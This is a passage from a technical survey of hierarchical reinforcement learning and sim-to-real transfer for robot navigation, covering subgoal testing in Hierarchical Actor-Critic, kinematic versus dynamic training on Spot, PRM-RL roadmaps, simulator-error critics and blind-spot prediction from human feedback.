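When both levels learn at the same time, the low-level policy may miss a subgoal today and reach it easily after more training. Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, introduced a method for this situation called Hierarchical Actor-Critic. It works as follows:

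1. The high-level policy proposes a subgoal, and the low-level policy has up to H actions to reach it. In the simulated robot tasks, H was generally 20 to 30 for agents with two levels and 10 for agents with three.
2. If the low-level policy misses, the program records the attempt as if the high-level policy had asked for the place the robot actually reached. The reward is 0 if that place is the final goal and −1 otherwise.
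3. For 30% of subgoals, the program runs a test in which the low-level policy acts without the random variation it normally adds to explore. If it still misses, the program also records the original subgoal with a reward of −H.

The second step hides the low-level policy's failures so that the high-level policy can learn as if the low-level policy were already perfect. The tests restore some of that information. Without them, the high-level policy always learned to set subgoals that the low-level policy could not reach in time. Penalising every miss, including those during random exploration, also worked much worse than using the tests. Levy and colleagues think this made the high-level policy too cautious, because random variation makes distant subgoals easier to miss.

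*Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020) adopts the tests and describes them as a way for the higher level to learn what the lower level can currently do. But the tests teach it the low-level policy's range better than its specific weaknesses. If a subgoal is too far away for any policy to reach, the only records of it are penalties. If it is within range but the current policy often misses it, the penalties are averaged with more favourable records from times when the robot did end up there. Suppose H is 10 and there are four records worth −2 for every penalty of −10. The average is −3.6, so the high-level policy still chooses this subgoal over a reliable alternative worth −4.

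Levy and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged "ant" that had to navigate through four rooms. Agents with three levels did better than those with two, which did better than agents with a single policy, and the same order held in all their other tasks. They also used a four-room grid world, but the version of the method for grid worlds leaves out the subgoal tests, so that result isn't evidence for the tests. Every agent was trained and tested in the same simulator, so the penalties in training always matched the failures it would face in testing.

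### Three walking robots and two kinds of simulated motion

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, questioned whether a high-level policy should train on top of a simulated walking controller at all. They trained point-goal policies for three four-legged robots: Unitree's A1 and AlienGo, and Boston Dynamics' larger Spot. Once per second, the policy receives a depth image and the goal's relative position, and it outputs a forward, a sideways and a turning speed. The team trained it with two kinds of motion:

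- With dynamic control, a hand-designed walking controller turns the speeds into leg movements, and the simulator calculates the resulting forces 240 times per second.
- With kinematic control, the simulator ignores the legs. It moves the robot straight to where the commanded speeds would take it, or leaves it in place if it would collide there.

The walking controller is not a learned policy, but its errors in simulation can still bias the learned policy above it.

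The team trained policies in two indoor simulators, Habitat and iGibson, with three training runs for each combination of robot, simulator and motion. They tested all the policies in 1,100 simulated episodes. The kinematic policies did better even when a simulated walking controller moved the robot, although they had never trained with one. For the A1 in iGibson, for example, the kinematic policies succeeded in 62.1% of episodes and the dynamic ones in 24.2%.

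This comparison was slightly unfair to the dynamic policies, because the main tests used a different walking controller from the one they were trained with. The test controller followed commands more accurately but was too slow to use in training. In a second test with the training controller, the kinematic policies still did better in all but one case. For the AlienGo in Habitat, they succeeded in 68.9% of episodes, compared with 45.4% for the dynamic policies.

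Truong and colleagues then ran the Spot policies on a real Spot in an office lobby, over five routes averaging 10 metres. They tested three policies per condition, for a total of 15 runs per condition. Spot's built-in collision avoidance kept it 10 centimetres from obstacles, so the team counted a collision whenever the robot came within 20 centimetres.

| Training | Success in a simulated copy of the lobby | Success on Spot | SPL on Spot | Commands per run | Collisions per run |
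|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat, dynamic | 60% | 40% | 0.28 | 107.9 | 41.2 |
| iGibson, dynamic | 20% | 67% | 0.47 | 76.8 | 12.9 |
| Habitat, kinematic | 93% | 100% | 0.83 | 26.4 | 3.1 |
| Habitat, kinematic with motion errors | 80% | 100% | 0.89 | 22.7 | 2.8 |

For the last row, the team ran 6,000 trials to measure how far Spot's actual speed differed from the commanded speed, then added similar random errors during training. Fifteen runs is a small sample, but the difference between 40% and 100% is too large to be luck.

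### Did the policies compensate for the wrong errors?

Truong and colleagues argue that a policy learns to compensate for the errors of the controller it trains with. Suppose a simulated robot drifts left at 0.10 metres per second, and the policy learns to command an extra 0.10 to the right. If the real robot instead drifts right at 0.05, it will veer to the right at 0.15 metres per second. With a policy trained on perfect motion, it would veer at only 0.05. Either policy can correct the robot's course when it next observes the goal, but in a narrow doorway that may be too late.

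The dynamic policies' behaviour on Spot fits this argument. They commanded lower speeds than the kinematic policies, which the team attributes partly to the simulated controller, which can be unstable at high speeds. In training, a fall carried a 5-point penalty and ended the episode, so moving slowly was a sensible precaution, like the detour in the invented example. The real Spot is stable at those speeds, so moving slowly only wasted time. If this explanation is right, the high-level policy learned to avoid a weakness in the low-level controller that existed only in simulation.

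Tests across simulators provide further support. Dynamic policies trained in Habitat always did worse in iGibson, and for the A1 the gap grew from 7.8 percentage points after 12 million training steps to 27.2 after 50 million. The team interprets this as growing dependence on one simulator's physics. But the gap could also grow because the policy improves in Habitat, since a policy that succeeds 10% of the time can't lose more than 10 points. For the other two robots, the gap was only about 2 points larger at the end than at the start.

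The iGibson policies' results are harder to explain. They succeeded in 10 of 15 runs on Spot but only 3 of 15 in the simulated lobby. If compensating for the wrong errors had been their main problem, moving to a different controller should have lowered their success rate. The simulated robot may have walked so badly that even a reasonable policy failed.

The kinematic policies may instead have done better because they had more experience. Kinematic simulation is much faster, so they trained for about 500 million steps and the dynamic policies for about 50 million. Truong and colleagues say this difference is why the kinematic policies did better in simulation and part of why the dynamic policies got stuck near obstacles on Spot. Dynamic A1 policies trained for seven days instead of three still scored 12 points lower than the kinematic ones, but they had taken only a tenth as many steps. Testing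 a kinematic policy after 50 million steps would show how much of the advantage comes from experience.

Spot's own controller may also explain part of the result. In the team's measurements, its speed errors averaged almost zero and typically varied by 0.05 to 0.07 metres per second, compared with a top commanded speed of 0.5. For a policy that only commands speeds, a simulated robot that moves exactly as commanded was therefore probably a more accurate model of Spot than one with simulated legs. A robot that follows commands less accurately could give the opposite result. Janny and colleagues' wheeled robot, for instance, rarely reached its goal unless its policy had trained with a realistic motion model.

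Researchers disagree about which level suffers most from an inaccurate simulator. *Generative World Models of Tasks* (2025) argues that the high-level policy often transfers well because most of the gap between simulation and reality is in the low-level motor policies. The results on Spot suggest that this depends on how the high-level policy is trained, since a policy trained on top of a simulated controller can learn behavior that depends on the controller's errors. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) adds that the timing between the levels is easy to maintain in simulation but easily disrupted on real robots.

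Researchers have also studied simplified simulators for low-level control. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) describes a humanoid walking policy trained in a model without joint friction, delays or torque limits, whose behaviour was then transferred to a detailed simulation. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), on a robotic fish, suggests that a policy exploits whatever its simulator can't distinguish, and that limiting the policy's commands can keep it within the range where the simulator is reliable. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't proved this, because they never ran an unrestricted policy on the fish.

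### Correcting the simulation with real measurements

Engineers can use data from the robot to correct the simulated legs instead of removing them from the simulation. *QuadVerse* does this for a Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot. Its navigation policy issues speed commands five times per second to a walking policy that runs 50 times per second. *GS-Playground* (2026) uses the same arrangement and rates, and freezes the walking policy while the navigation policy trains.

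QuadVerse recorded about 10 minutes of real walking, replayed the joint commands in simulation and trained a second network to adjust each command until the simulated joints moved like the real ones. It then froze this network, left it in the simulation and trained the walking policy further. The adjustments stand in for motor delays and friction that the simulator leaves out.

This network can learn the wrong corrections from the same recording, because a robot may leave its expected path when a foot slips as well as when a motor responds late. So the team first reconstructed the terrain and estimated its friction. Replaying the commands on this terrain reduced the average joint error from 0.127 to 0.043 radians. When the correction network was trained on flat simulated ground instead, the error was 0.064 radians, probably because some of its adjustments compensated for the missing terrain.

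In the final test, the robot had 25 seconds to reach a coloured cone outdoors. It succeeded in 84% of 25 real trials, compared with 92% in simulation. Without the motor correction, it succeeded in 76% of real trials, a difference of only two trials. The average time to reach the cone is somewhat better evidence that the correction helped, since it rose from 14.2 to 18.2 seconds without the correction. Reconstructing the scene mattered much more, since success fell to 36% without it. In this system, the engineers look for errors in the simulated legs before training the navigation policy, so the policy doesn't have to detect them.

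A hand-written supervisor can also use real data directly. *Collision-Free Is Not Enough* (Sun, Pong and Wang, 2026) describes one for a robot with wheeled legs whose built-in gaits the researchers could not inspect or retrain. An earlier version of their system had stalled at the first ledge in both full-speed runs, because the climbing gait works only if the robot approaches from nearly the right position and angle. A person then drove the robot along the route for 27 minutes in total, and the supervisor stored one successful approach to each ledge.

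The new supervisor checks the robot's position 0.7 metres before each ledge. If the robot is more than 10 centimetres or 10 degrees off the stored approach, it turns or backs up and tries again. In simulations with noisy position estimates, this raised the share of disturbed approaches within those limits from 24.1% to 88.6%. The real robot completed all six runs of a 271-metre competition course. The stored approaches come from the real gaits, so a simulator can't bias them. But one success does not show how far the robot can safely deviate, and the team chose the limits by hand.

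### Predicting where a walking robot will fail

A supervisor can also learn an explicit model of how the level below responds to commands. *Learned Perceptive Forward Dynamics Model for Safe and Platform-aware Robotic Navigation* (Roth, Frey and colleagues, 2025) trains such a model for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The model's inputs are the robot's recent movements and joint readings, a height map of the ground nearby and a possible sequence of speed commands. It predicts the robot's position over the next five seconds and the probability of a failure, such as a collision. A planner then compares 2,048 command sequences and favours those that end near the goal without a high predicted risk of failure.

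The training data came from simulated robots running the same walking policy as the real robot, so the model can learn that policy's weaknesses. Roth and colleagues showed this with Barry, another four-legged robot, by training one model on a robust walking policy and another on a "quiet" policy designed for mostly flat ground. Given the same commands, the two models predicted different movements, each consistent with what its walking policy could do.

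In simulated scenes with stairs and ramps, the model detected 87% of failures, and 84% of its warnings were correct. The table shows how often planners reached the goal in simulation.

| Planner | Walls, pillars and mazes | Stairs and ramps |
|---|---|---|
| With the learned model | 88% | 74% |
| With the learned model, ignoring predicted risk | 86% | 69% |
| With a rule-based estimate of walkable terrain | 83% | 33% |

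Ignoring the predicted risk lowers performance by only 2 to 5 points, but this probably understates how much predicting failures matters. The model also learns to predict that the robot stays where it is after a failure. A command sequence that ends in a collision therefore appears to make little progress, and the planner tends to reject it even without a separate risk estimate.

The team then trained the model further on recordings of the real robot in forest, in snow and on pavement. This reduced its position errors by 30% to 34%, even on pavement, which a simulator should reproduce fairly well. However, an operator had driven safely to protect the robot, so the recordings contained no collisions. The recordings could therefore correct the model's predictions of ordinary movement but not of collisions, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that simulated failures don't perfectly match real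 ones.

A model trained on data without failures may not predict them. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes neural networks trained to simulate a newer ANYmal from 10,000 rows of recorded data, none of which contained a fall. Walking policies trained inside these learned simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes, but in all 80 episodes with proper physics. Even when the networks were given the true history of a robot about to fall, they predicted the fall only 0 to 12% of the time. A supervisor trained only on safe driving could be just as overconfident.

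Another approach is to look for the simulator's errors directly. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses a second network, called a critic, to find where a learned simulator is inaccurate so that further training can concentrate there. In a small navigation example, the critic found errors at a narrow gap in a wall, where the wind was complicated. The critic detects errors in the simulator rather than weaknesses in a policy, but a supervisor could use the same information to treat success at such a gap with suspicion.

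### Testing whether the high level detects a bias

A direct test has to separate what the high-level policy learns from how well the low-level policy walks. Sahoo, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did part of this with a simulated two-legged robot in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Collision-Free Locomotion of an Underactuated Biped*. They trained both levels together, then froze the walking policy and had conventional planners control it through the same speed commands. Among fixed obstacles, the learned high-level policy succeeded in 98 of 100 trials, while two planners that used a map, A* and RRT*, succeeded in 76 and 78.

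Sahoo and colleagues explain that the learned policy commands only what the robot can do, whereas the planners command turns that lead to falls and time-outs. This fits A*, which had 22 failures without a collision, but not RRT*, whose 22 failures were all collisions. The training reward provides better evidence. It penalised the high-level policy when the robot tilted, drifted sideways or strained its joints, and when the team removed these penalties, more of the failures were falls. The high-level policy never received the robot's tilt as an input, so it apparently learned from the penalties which commands to avoid.

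The walking policy had also adapted to the high-level policy's commands during joint training, which may have put the planners at a disadvantage. The results come from one training run. Both levels used the same simulator throughout, so the experiment can't distinguish a real limit of the robot from a flaw in the simulator.

To make that distinction, researchers could plant a flaw, for example by making a simulated walking controller stumble on fast left turns. They would train one high-level policy with this controller and another with a sound one, for the same number of steps, and then swap the controllers. If only the first policy slowed down for left turns before the swap, it would have learned the flaw. If it still slowed down after the swap, it would not have detected that the flaw was gone. Truong and colleagues' tests across simulators resemble this swap, but the simulators and controllers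 differed in many ways at once.

To detect the change, the policy would have to compare the motion it commanded with the motion that followed. The policies on Spot had a memory and a continually updated goal position, so they may have had enough information to do this. But each had trained with only one kind of motion, so learning the comparison would have done little to increase its reward. Training with many different controllers would make the comparison more useful, but errors that never affect the robot's success in simulation would still not affect the reward.

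## Roadmaps that keep only the routes a learned policy can drive

A high-level policy trained by trial and error learns about the low-level policy's weaknesses only through their effect on its reward. A planner can measure those weaknesses directly by running the low-level policy many times on each short stretch of a building, then using only the stretches where the policy reliably reaches the end. Faust, Ramirez and colleagues at Google introduced this method in *PRM-RL* (2017). Francis, Faust and colleagues improved it in *Long-Range Indoor Navigation with PRM-RL* (2019) and tested it on robots over a total of 5.8 kilometres.

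A probabilistic roadmap (PRM) is a standard planning method that scatters random points over the free space of a map and connects nearby points into a graph. An ordinary PRM connects two points if the straight line between them is clear, whereas PRM-RL connects them if the learned policy can drive from one to the other.

### Testing each connection

In the 2019 version, the low-level policy learns on one floor plan, 23 by 18 metres. Five times per second, it receives 64 distance readings from a simulated laser scanner, along with the goal's relative position, and sets a forward speed and a turning speed. The simulator adds random noise to the readings and ends the episode at any collision. An automatic search tries many weightings of the reward and keeps the policy that reaches its goal most often. That policy works over about 10 metres, but it has no map and can get trapped behind a long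 wall.

The planner then tests this policy on a map of the building where the robot will work:

```
BUILD THE ROADMAP
scatter random points over the free space of the map
for each pair of points A and B up to 10 metres apart:
    failures = 0
    repeat 20 times:
        place the simulated robot in a random pose around A
        run the policy towards B until it arrives,
            collides or runs out of time
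        if it did not arrive, add 1 to failures
        if failures = 3, reject this pair and go to the next
    keep the connection from A to B
    store the average distance driven as its length

DRIVE TO A GOAL
add the start and the goal to the roadmap
find the shortest path through the kept connections
for each point on that path:
    give the point to the policy as its subgoal
    run the policy until it arrives
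    if it collides or runs out of time, report a failure
```

A connection therefore needs at least 18 successes in 20 trials, or 90%. The policy can steer around corners and small obstacles, so the roadmap can connect points with no clear line between them. In three test buildings, PRM-RL's densest roadmaps had 78% more connections than straight-line roadmaps with the same number of points. PRM-RL's roadmaps also leave out places that look clear on the map but where the policy often fails. Each roadmap fits only the policy used to build it, so a retrained policy needs a new one.

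Repeated trials can also reveal risks that build up with distance. Francis and colleagues consider a robot that keeps a fixed distance from any wall while random errors push it sideways. If q is the chance that an error pushes it into a given wall during one step, w is the number of walls beside it, L is the length of the path and s is the length of a step, then

$$P(\text{no collision}) = (1 - wq)^{L/s}$$

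Suppose the robot stays three standard deviations of its sideways error from each wall, which makes q about 0.135%. Over 10 metres, in 5-centimetre steps, it gets through 76% of the time beside one wall and 58% of the time between two. A policy that judges safety by the distance to the nearest wall would rate both paths equally safe. Simulated trials would show the difference, and both connections would usually fail the test.

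### Success rates in three buildings

Francis and colleagues tested two kinds of roadmap. The sparse ones had 0.4 points per square metre and kept a route if the policy succeeded in at least 90% of trials. The dense ones had one point per square metre and kept a route only if all 20 trials succeeded. They simulated 250 trips of up to 100 metres in each of three office buildings that the policy had not trained in.

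The comparison included two hand-written controllers that followed straight-line roadmaps. One steers as if the goal attracted the robot and obstacles repelled it, and the other repeatedly picks a speed and turn that look safe for the next moment. The comparison measured computation by the number of collision checks, in which the simulator tests whether the robot is touching anything.

| System | Success, sparse roadmap | Success, dense roadmap | Collision checks, dense roadmap |
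|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, no roadmap | 8.5% | 8.5% | none |
| Straight-line roadmap, straight-line driving | 12.4% | 9.5% | 9 million |
| Straight-line roadmap, attracting and repelling forces | 29.2% | 28.1% | 9 million |
| Straight-line roadmap, safe-speed controller | 40.5% | 40.1% | 9 million |
| PRM-RL | 86.5% | 91.7% | 360 million |

Adding points to the straight-line roadmaps did not help, whereas PRM-RL gained about five percentage points from its dense setting. But none of these systems used the learned policy to follow a straight-line roadmap, so the table can't show how much of PRM-RL's advantage comes from testing the connections and how much from the policy driving better. In a separate experiment, more simulated trips succeeded when the team raised the share of trials that a connection had to pass, which suggests that the testing matters.

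### When every connection passes but the route fails

The 2017 version shows that success rates predicted from a roadmap can be too high even when the simulator stays the same. Faust and colleagues required each connection to have an 85% success rate over 20 trials, and predicted each route's success rate by multiplying the rates of its connections. For their densest roadmaps, the average prediction was between 90% and 95%, depending on the building, but only 38% to 56% of the routes succeeded in simulation.

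They attribute some of these failures to inertia. The policy did not have to stop at each point, so the robot could still be moving towards the old subgoal when it received the new one. The trials tested each connection separately, so they did not reproduce this. Choosing connections by their trial results probably made the predictions worse, because a connection that passes partly by luck has an observed success rate above its true one.

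Long routes also multiply small risks. After s successes in n trials, Francis and colleagues estimate a connection's true success rate as

$$\frac{s + 1}{n + 2}$$

This cautious formula gives 95.5% for 20 successes out of 20 and about 86% for 18 out of 20. Over a route with about ten connections, the chance of success would be 62% and 22% respectively. The measured rates of 91.7% and 86.5% are much higher, so most connections on those routes were probably more reliable than the formula suggests. The stricter rule still has a large advantage on long routes.

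### Four days of computing for one roadmap

The largest test covered a complex of four connected buildings measuring 288 by 163 metres, more than a hundred times the area of the training floor. The planner scattered 15,900 points, tested 1.4 million possible connections and kept 689,000. This took four days and 1.1 billion collision checks on a computing cluster with 300 parallel workers. PRM-RL completed 57.3% of 1,000 random trips of up to a kilometre. When trips were limited to the usual 100 metres, it completed 82.3%.

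The cost follows from the number of trials and their length. A building with area A and ρ points per square metre has Aρ points, each with a number of neighbours proportional to ρd², where d is the maximum length of a connection. The planner runs up to n trials for each pair, and each trial covers a distance of roughly d. The total is therefore proportional to

$$A\,\rho^2\,d^3\,n$$

Raising the density from 0.4 points to one point per square metre should multiply the computation needed to build a roadmap by 6.25. In the three office buildings, it grew only 4.9-fold, probably because the dense roadmaps required 20 successes out of 20, so a single failure ended the test. The stricter rule thus produces a better roadmap with less computation. The roadmap only has to be built once for each building and policy, and the planner then finds a route in under a second.

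### Robot trials

For the robot trials, the team built roadmaps from maps the robots had made with their own sensors. On an office floor, the robot completed 23 of 27 runs. In a much larger office, it completed three of eight runs with a sparse roadmap and 11 of 13 with a dense one, including a 221-metre drive. In a mock living room, it attempted the same 64 trips with each roadmap and completed 55 with the sparse one and 59 with the dense one.

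The robots succeeded in 85.8% of 176 runs, and Francis and colleagues report an average gap between simulation and reality of 7.43%. Nearly three-quarters of the runs were in the living room, so the overall success rate is relatively weak evidence of performance on long trips through offices. The robots were also at a slight disadvantage compared with the simulation, because emergency stops ended some runs before any contact, and the simulator would not have counted these as collisions.

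Francis and colleagues credit the small gap to the robot-made maps. An architect's floor plan leaves out furniture and may be out of date, while a map made by the robot contains the clutter and measurement errors the robot will face when driving. Testing connections on that map made the simulation more realistic but also harder. In three robot-made maps, dense roadmaps succeeded in 89% of simulated trips, slightly below the 91.7% on floor plans. The sensor probably helped too, since laser distances are much easier to simulate than camera images.

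The simulator can mispredict individual routes even when the average gap is small. On the map of the large office, using a roadmap that required 20 successes out of 20, the simulated robot completed only 58.8% of 1,000 random trips, while the real robot completed 84.6% of its 13 runs there. The real robot's trips were probably easier, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

The paper also describes an error that a roadmap could easily miss. At one site, curtains behind a glass wall persistently shifted the robot's position estimate by half a metre. The robot drove dangerously close to the wall for long distances, despite a separate safety system. Francis and colleagues present PRM-RL as a way to keep connections with this problem out of the roadmap, but that works only if the simulated robot also misjudges its position near the glass. They tested the system with random position errors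 of up to 0.9 metres, and its success rate fell by less than 10%. But those errors averaged zero, so they could cancel out over several steps, unlike the error at the glass wall, which was always in the same direction.

### What more trials cannot reveal

The test of a connection can be wrong because of sampling error, where an unreliable connection passes by luck, or simulator error, where the connection works in the simulator but not in the building. Repeated trials reduce only sampling error.

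The table gives the probability that each of three hypothetical connections passes under three rules. The first connection works 70% of the time both in the simulator and on the robot, the second works 99% of the time in both, and the third works 99% of the time in the simulator but only 30% on the robot because of a simulator flaw.

| Success in the simulator | Success on the robot | Passes 18 of 20 | Passes 20 of 20 | Passes 180 of 200 |
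|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 3.5% | 0.08% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.9% | 81.8% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 30% | 99.9% | 81.8% | almost 100% |

More trials or a stricter rule can remove the 70% connection. But the last two rows are identical under every rule, because both connections succeed at the same rate in the simulator. If the planner demanded 200 successes out of 200, it would reject the flawed connection 87% of the time, the same rate as the sound one.

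Bayes' rule expresses the same point. If D stands for everything the planner records in simulation, then

$$\frac{P(\text{flawed} \mid D)}{P(\text{sound} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{flawed})}{P(\text{sound})} \times \frac{P(D \mid \text{flawed})}{P(D \mid \text{sound})}$$

The last fraction is 1, so the planner is as uncertain after the trials as it was before them. The same argument applies to any supervisor that relies on these records, including a neural network of any size that learns to predict failures from them.

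A planner that searches for the shortest route may use flawed connections more often than chance, because a flaw can create an apparent shortcut, such as a gap that is passable only in the simulator. If 1% of connections were flawed and routes used connections at random, about 10% of routes with ten connections would include at least one flawed connection. Choosing the shortest routes could raise that share.

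The argument holds only if the supervisor has no outside knowledge. PRM-RL counts any collision as a failure because its designers know what a collision does to a real robot. If its trials had checked only for arrival, in a simulator that lets the robot slide along walls, it would have kept connections that the policy completes by sliding. A supervisor can detect that shortcut from a record of contacts, but only if its designers already know that contact matters. It could not infer from simulator records alone that the curtains behind a glass wall will confuse the robot.

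### Evidence from outside the simulator

The argument fails if domain randomisation includes at least one setting that reproduces the real problem. Suppose the planner divides the 20 trials equally among four settings, and in one of them the flawed connection succeeds only 30% of the time, as it does on the robot. The connection's chance of passing the 18-of-20 test falls from 99.9% to about 14%. If all 20 trials must succeed, it falls to about 0.2%. As with the coloured doors, someone has to think of the right setting, for example a constant position error near glass as well as random noise. With a wide range of settings, however, the planner may reject good connections that fail only under conditions the robot will never meet.

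A second simulator can help reveal a flaw that nobody has identified in advance, as long as it doesn't have the same flaw. If a connection succeeds in one simulator and fails in the other, at least one simulator must be inaccurate. The disagreement doesn't show which one, so the planner would have to avoid the connection or try it on the robot. Agreement is weaker evidence that the connection works when both simulators use the same maps, sensor models or default settings.

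Real runs test for this flaw most directly. If a connection's true success rate is 30%, three runs on the robot have a 97% chance of including at least one failure, compared with 3% for a sound connection with a 99% success rate. Three real runs are therefore more informative about this flaw than any number of simulated ones.

The roadmap for the four-building complex has 689,000 connections. Driving each one three times would take about two million runs. Even at 20 seconds per run, that is more than a year of continuous driving, so the robot has to choose where to collect data. It could start with the connections that appear in many planned routes, or learn from the routes it drives in normal use. PRM-RL does neither, because its roadmap stays fixed after construction, but other systems update their route graphs during deployment.

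### A critic that looks for the simulator's errors

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* offers a way to choose which data to collect. It covers learned simulators, networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. Training usually minimises the network's average prediction error. But a policy trained inside the simulator may spend much of its time in the few places where the predictions are wrong, so a low average error can be misleading.

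The paper instead judges a simulator by the policy for which it is most misleading. If $V_\pi(M)$ is the total reward that policy π earns in the true environment M, with later rewards counting for less, and $V_\pi(\hat M)$ is what it earns in the learned simulator, then the aim is

$$\min_{\hat M}\ \max_\pi\ \left| V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M) \right|$$

Trying every possible policy is impractical, so the researchers turn the search into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. A policy explores the true environment and earns a reward wherever the simulator mispredicts the next step. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the highest total reward a policy can earn, multiplied by a constant, is an upper limit on the difference in the formula above. Any policy's score in the simulator must therefore be close to its true score if none can collect much prediction error.

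The critic is the network that estimates these errors. The method repeats four steps:

1. The exploring policy collects transitions from the true environment, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.
2. The critic learns to give different scores to the true next state and the simulator's prediction.
3. The simulator trains on the new data so that the critic finds its predictions harder to distinguish from the true ones.
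4. The exploring policy trains to visit places where the critic still finds a large difference.

In the researchers' example of a windy gap, an agent has to cross a square with sides of length 1, from near the left edge to the right edge. It can move up to 0.1 in each direction per step. A wall down the middle has one gap, 0.1 high. Wind in the gap pushes the agent down by 0.05 per step, so an agent that enters at the centre and doesn't correct its course reaches the gap's lower edge after one step.

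The first simulator learns from random actions at points spread evenly over the square. If the windy area is as wide as the gap is high, it covers only 1% of the square, so a simulator that ignores the wind can still be accurate almost everywhere. But every successful route has to pass through the windy area. The prediction error here is the distance between the agent's simulated and actual positions. It is up to 0.05 per step in the wind, and up to 0.1 at the wall if the simulator lets the agent pass through.

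After the first round, the critic gave high error scores to the wall and the windy gap. The next rounds of data collection concentrated on the area in front of the gap, and the final simulator correctly predicted the downward push. A planner using the first simulator might have kept a connection straight through the gap, and more trials in that simulator would not have revealed the problem. The same kind of trial in the final simulator could reveal it.

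The critic can do this because it also uses data from the true environment. It needs a record of what happened there after each state and action, and new data from wherever the current simulator looks doubtful. The researchers list this as a limitation, since some robots can't collect data freely. They suggest the method could reweight a fixed set of recordings, but they haven't tested this. Reweighting also couldn't help with places the recordings don't cover.

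The researchers tested the method on standard control tasks, with the MuJoCo physics simulator as the "real" environment. Each method collected a million steps there and trained a simulator on them. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside these learned simulators. With the critic, the policies came close to the best possible score on all four tasks. They failed on three when the learned simulator was a standard one and its data came from a policy that only pursued the task's reward. At PRM-RL's rate of five commands per second, a robot would need about 56 hours to collect a million steps, and it would deliberately spend some of that time where its behaviour is hardest to predict.

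In a second comparison, on five tasks, the method reduced prediction errors in the most sensitive regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. This comparison is less convincing because the standard simulator was trained only on initial data that under-represented those regions, while the critic's method could collect more data.

An exploring policy rewarded only for finding prediction errors may also waste data on irrelevant ones, such as the researchers' example of errors in predicting a robot's chaotic movements after it has fallen. In the policy-training tests, they therefore rewarded the exploring policy equally for finding errors and for doing the task, which steers it towards errors that a competent policy is likely to encounter. With the same reward, an exploring policy for a roadmap would concentrate on places along useful routes.

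The critic also depends on accurate measurements of the environment. At the glass wall, the robot's position estimate was off by a constant half metre. If the robot moves forward 10 centimetres, the logged position moves forward by the same distance, as the simulator predicts. A critic that compares only logged positions would find almost no error while the robot drives too close to the wall. To detect the problem, the critic would also need the laser readings, or position measurements from a sensor that the glass doesn't affect.

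## Predicting simulator blind spots from human feedback

A few real runs can reveal a simulator flaw that no number of simulated trials would, but someone has to notice the robot's mistake. A person can do this but can't watch the robot all the time. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) used limited feedback to train a supervisor that predicts where a simulator-trained agent will go wrong and asks for help there. They tested it only on two simple games, using an altered copy of each game in place of the real world and a program in place of the person.

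### Situations that look the same

Their main example is a self-driving car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car's policy can't distinguish an ambulance from any other large white vehicle, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. More training in the same simulator can't fix this. Retraining on real roads doesn't help either if the policy's inputs stay the same, because a policy that learns to pull over for ambulances will also pull over for white vans. The team therefore left the policy unchanged and trained a second model to predict its mistakes.

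Let o be an observation (everything the policy receives as input), π(o) the action the policy has learned for it, and s a real state of the world. A(s, a) is 1 if action a is unacceptable in state s and 0 if it is acceptable. Then o is a blind spot if

$$A(s, \pi(o)) = 1 \quad \text{for at least one real state } s \text{ that produces } o$$

"Large white vehicle ahead" is therefore a blind spot even if 99 out of 100 such vehicles are vans.

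### From feedback to a warning

The method has five steps:

1. Collect labels. Each one records whether the policy's action was acceptable in some real state, but the program can only file it under the observation, so vans and ambulances end up together.
2. Combine the labels for each observation by expectation maximisation. The algorithm guesses which observations are blind spots, uses the guess to estimate how often blind spots and safe observations receive bad labels, then uses those rates to improve the guess. It repeats this until the estimates settle.
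3. Oversample the blind spots, repeating them until they are as common in the training data as safe observations.
4. Train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to estimate the probability that any observation is a blind spot, including ones that nobody has labelled.
5. Calibrate the classifier on held-out data by choosing a cutoff that flags the same share of observations as step 2 estimated.

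Without the oversampling in the third step, the classifier could reach high accuracy by labeling every observation "safe", which would be right 95% of the time if blind spots made up 5% of observations. But oversampling inflates the classifier's probabilities. At that 5% rate, by Bayes' rule, a score of 80% from balanced data corresponds to a true probability of only about 17%. The fifth step moves the cutoff but leaves the scores inflated, so they can't be read as probabilities.

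### Why good labels prove so little

If the labels are accurate, a single bad one proves that an observation is a blind spot, because the definition requires only one bad case. Good labels never prove that it is safe, since the next white vehicle could be an ambulance. Suppose a share α of observations are blind spots, and each visit to a blind spot produces a bad label with probability q. After k good labels and no bad ones, the probability that an observation is a blind spot is

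$$\frac{\alpha (1-q)^k}{\alpha (1-q)^k + 1 - \alpha}$$

With α at 10% and q at 20%, ten good labels lower the probability of a blind spot from 10% to 1.2%. If only one visit in a thousand goes wrong, the same ten labels lower it to just 9.9%. The algorithm estimates a single q for all blind spots, so if visits to most of them often go wrong, it will classify the ones where visits rarely go wrong as safe after far too few good labels.

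Bad labels from real people are weaker evidence than assumed above. *Q-OIL* (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. When they corrected the robot, their action was better than the robot's only 51.8% to 69.9% of the time. This doesn't directly measure false alarms, because the robot's action may have been bad even when the person's was no better. But if safe observations were mistakenly labeled bad on 5% of visits, one bad label in the example with q at 20% would raise the probability of a blind spot from 10% to only 31%, and a second would raise it to 64%.

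### Corrections and demonstrations

A person can provide labels by watching the agent act and interrupting when it does something unacceptable. The person can also demonstrate the task while the program compares each action with what the agent would have done. Demonstrations are usually easier to collect than corrections, but a difference between the two actions may be harmless, like passing a table on the left instead of the right. The person can review the differences afterwards and say which of the agent's choices would have been unacceptable.

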